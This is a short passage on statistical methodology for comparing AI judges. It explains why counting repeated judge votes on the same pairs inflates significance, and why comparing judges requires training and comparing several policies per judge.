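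Extra votes on the same pairs are a poor substitute for more pairs. Hossain and colleagues had ten open-weight judges vote on sets of 100 pairs. In one set, the difference looked significant when they counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations (z = 2.03), but not when they counted each pair once (z = 1.52). On one type of prompt, the difference looked significant only under the first method in 28% of sets.

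Even 780 decided comparisons only show whether people prefer one finished policy to another. They don't show that the preferred policy had the better judge, because a second run with the same judge might turn out differently, as Su's sweep and Zhou's repeated runs suggest. To compare judges, a developer has to train several policies with each judge and spread the comparisons across those policies.
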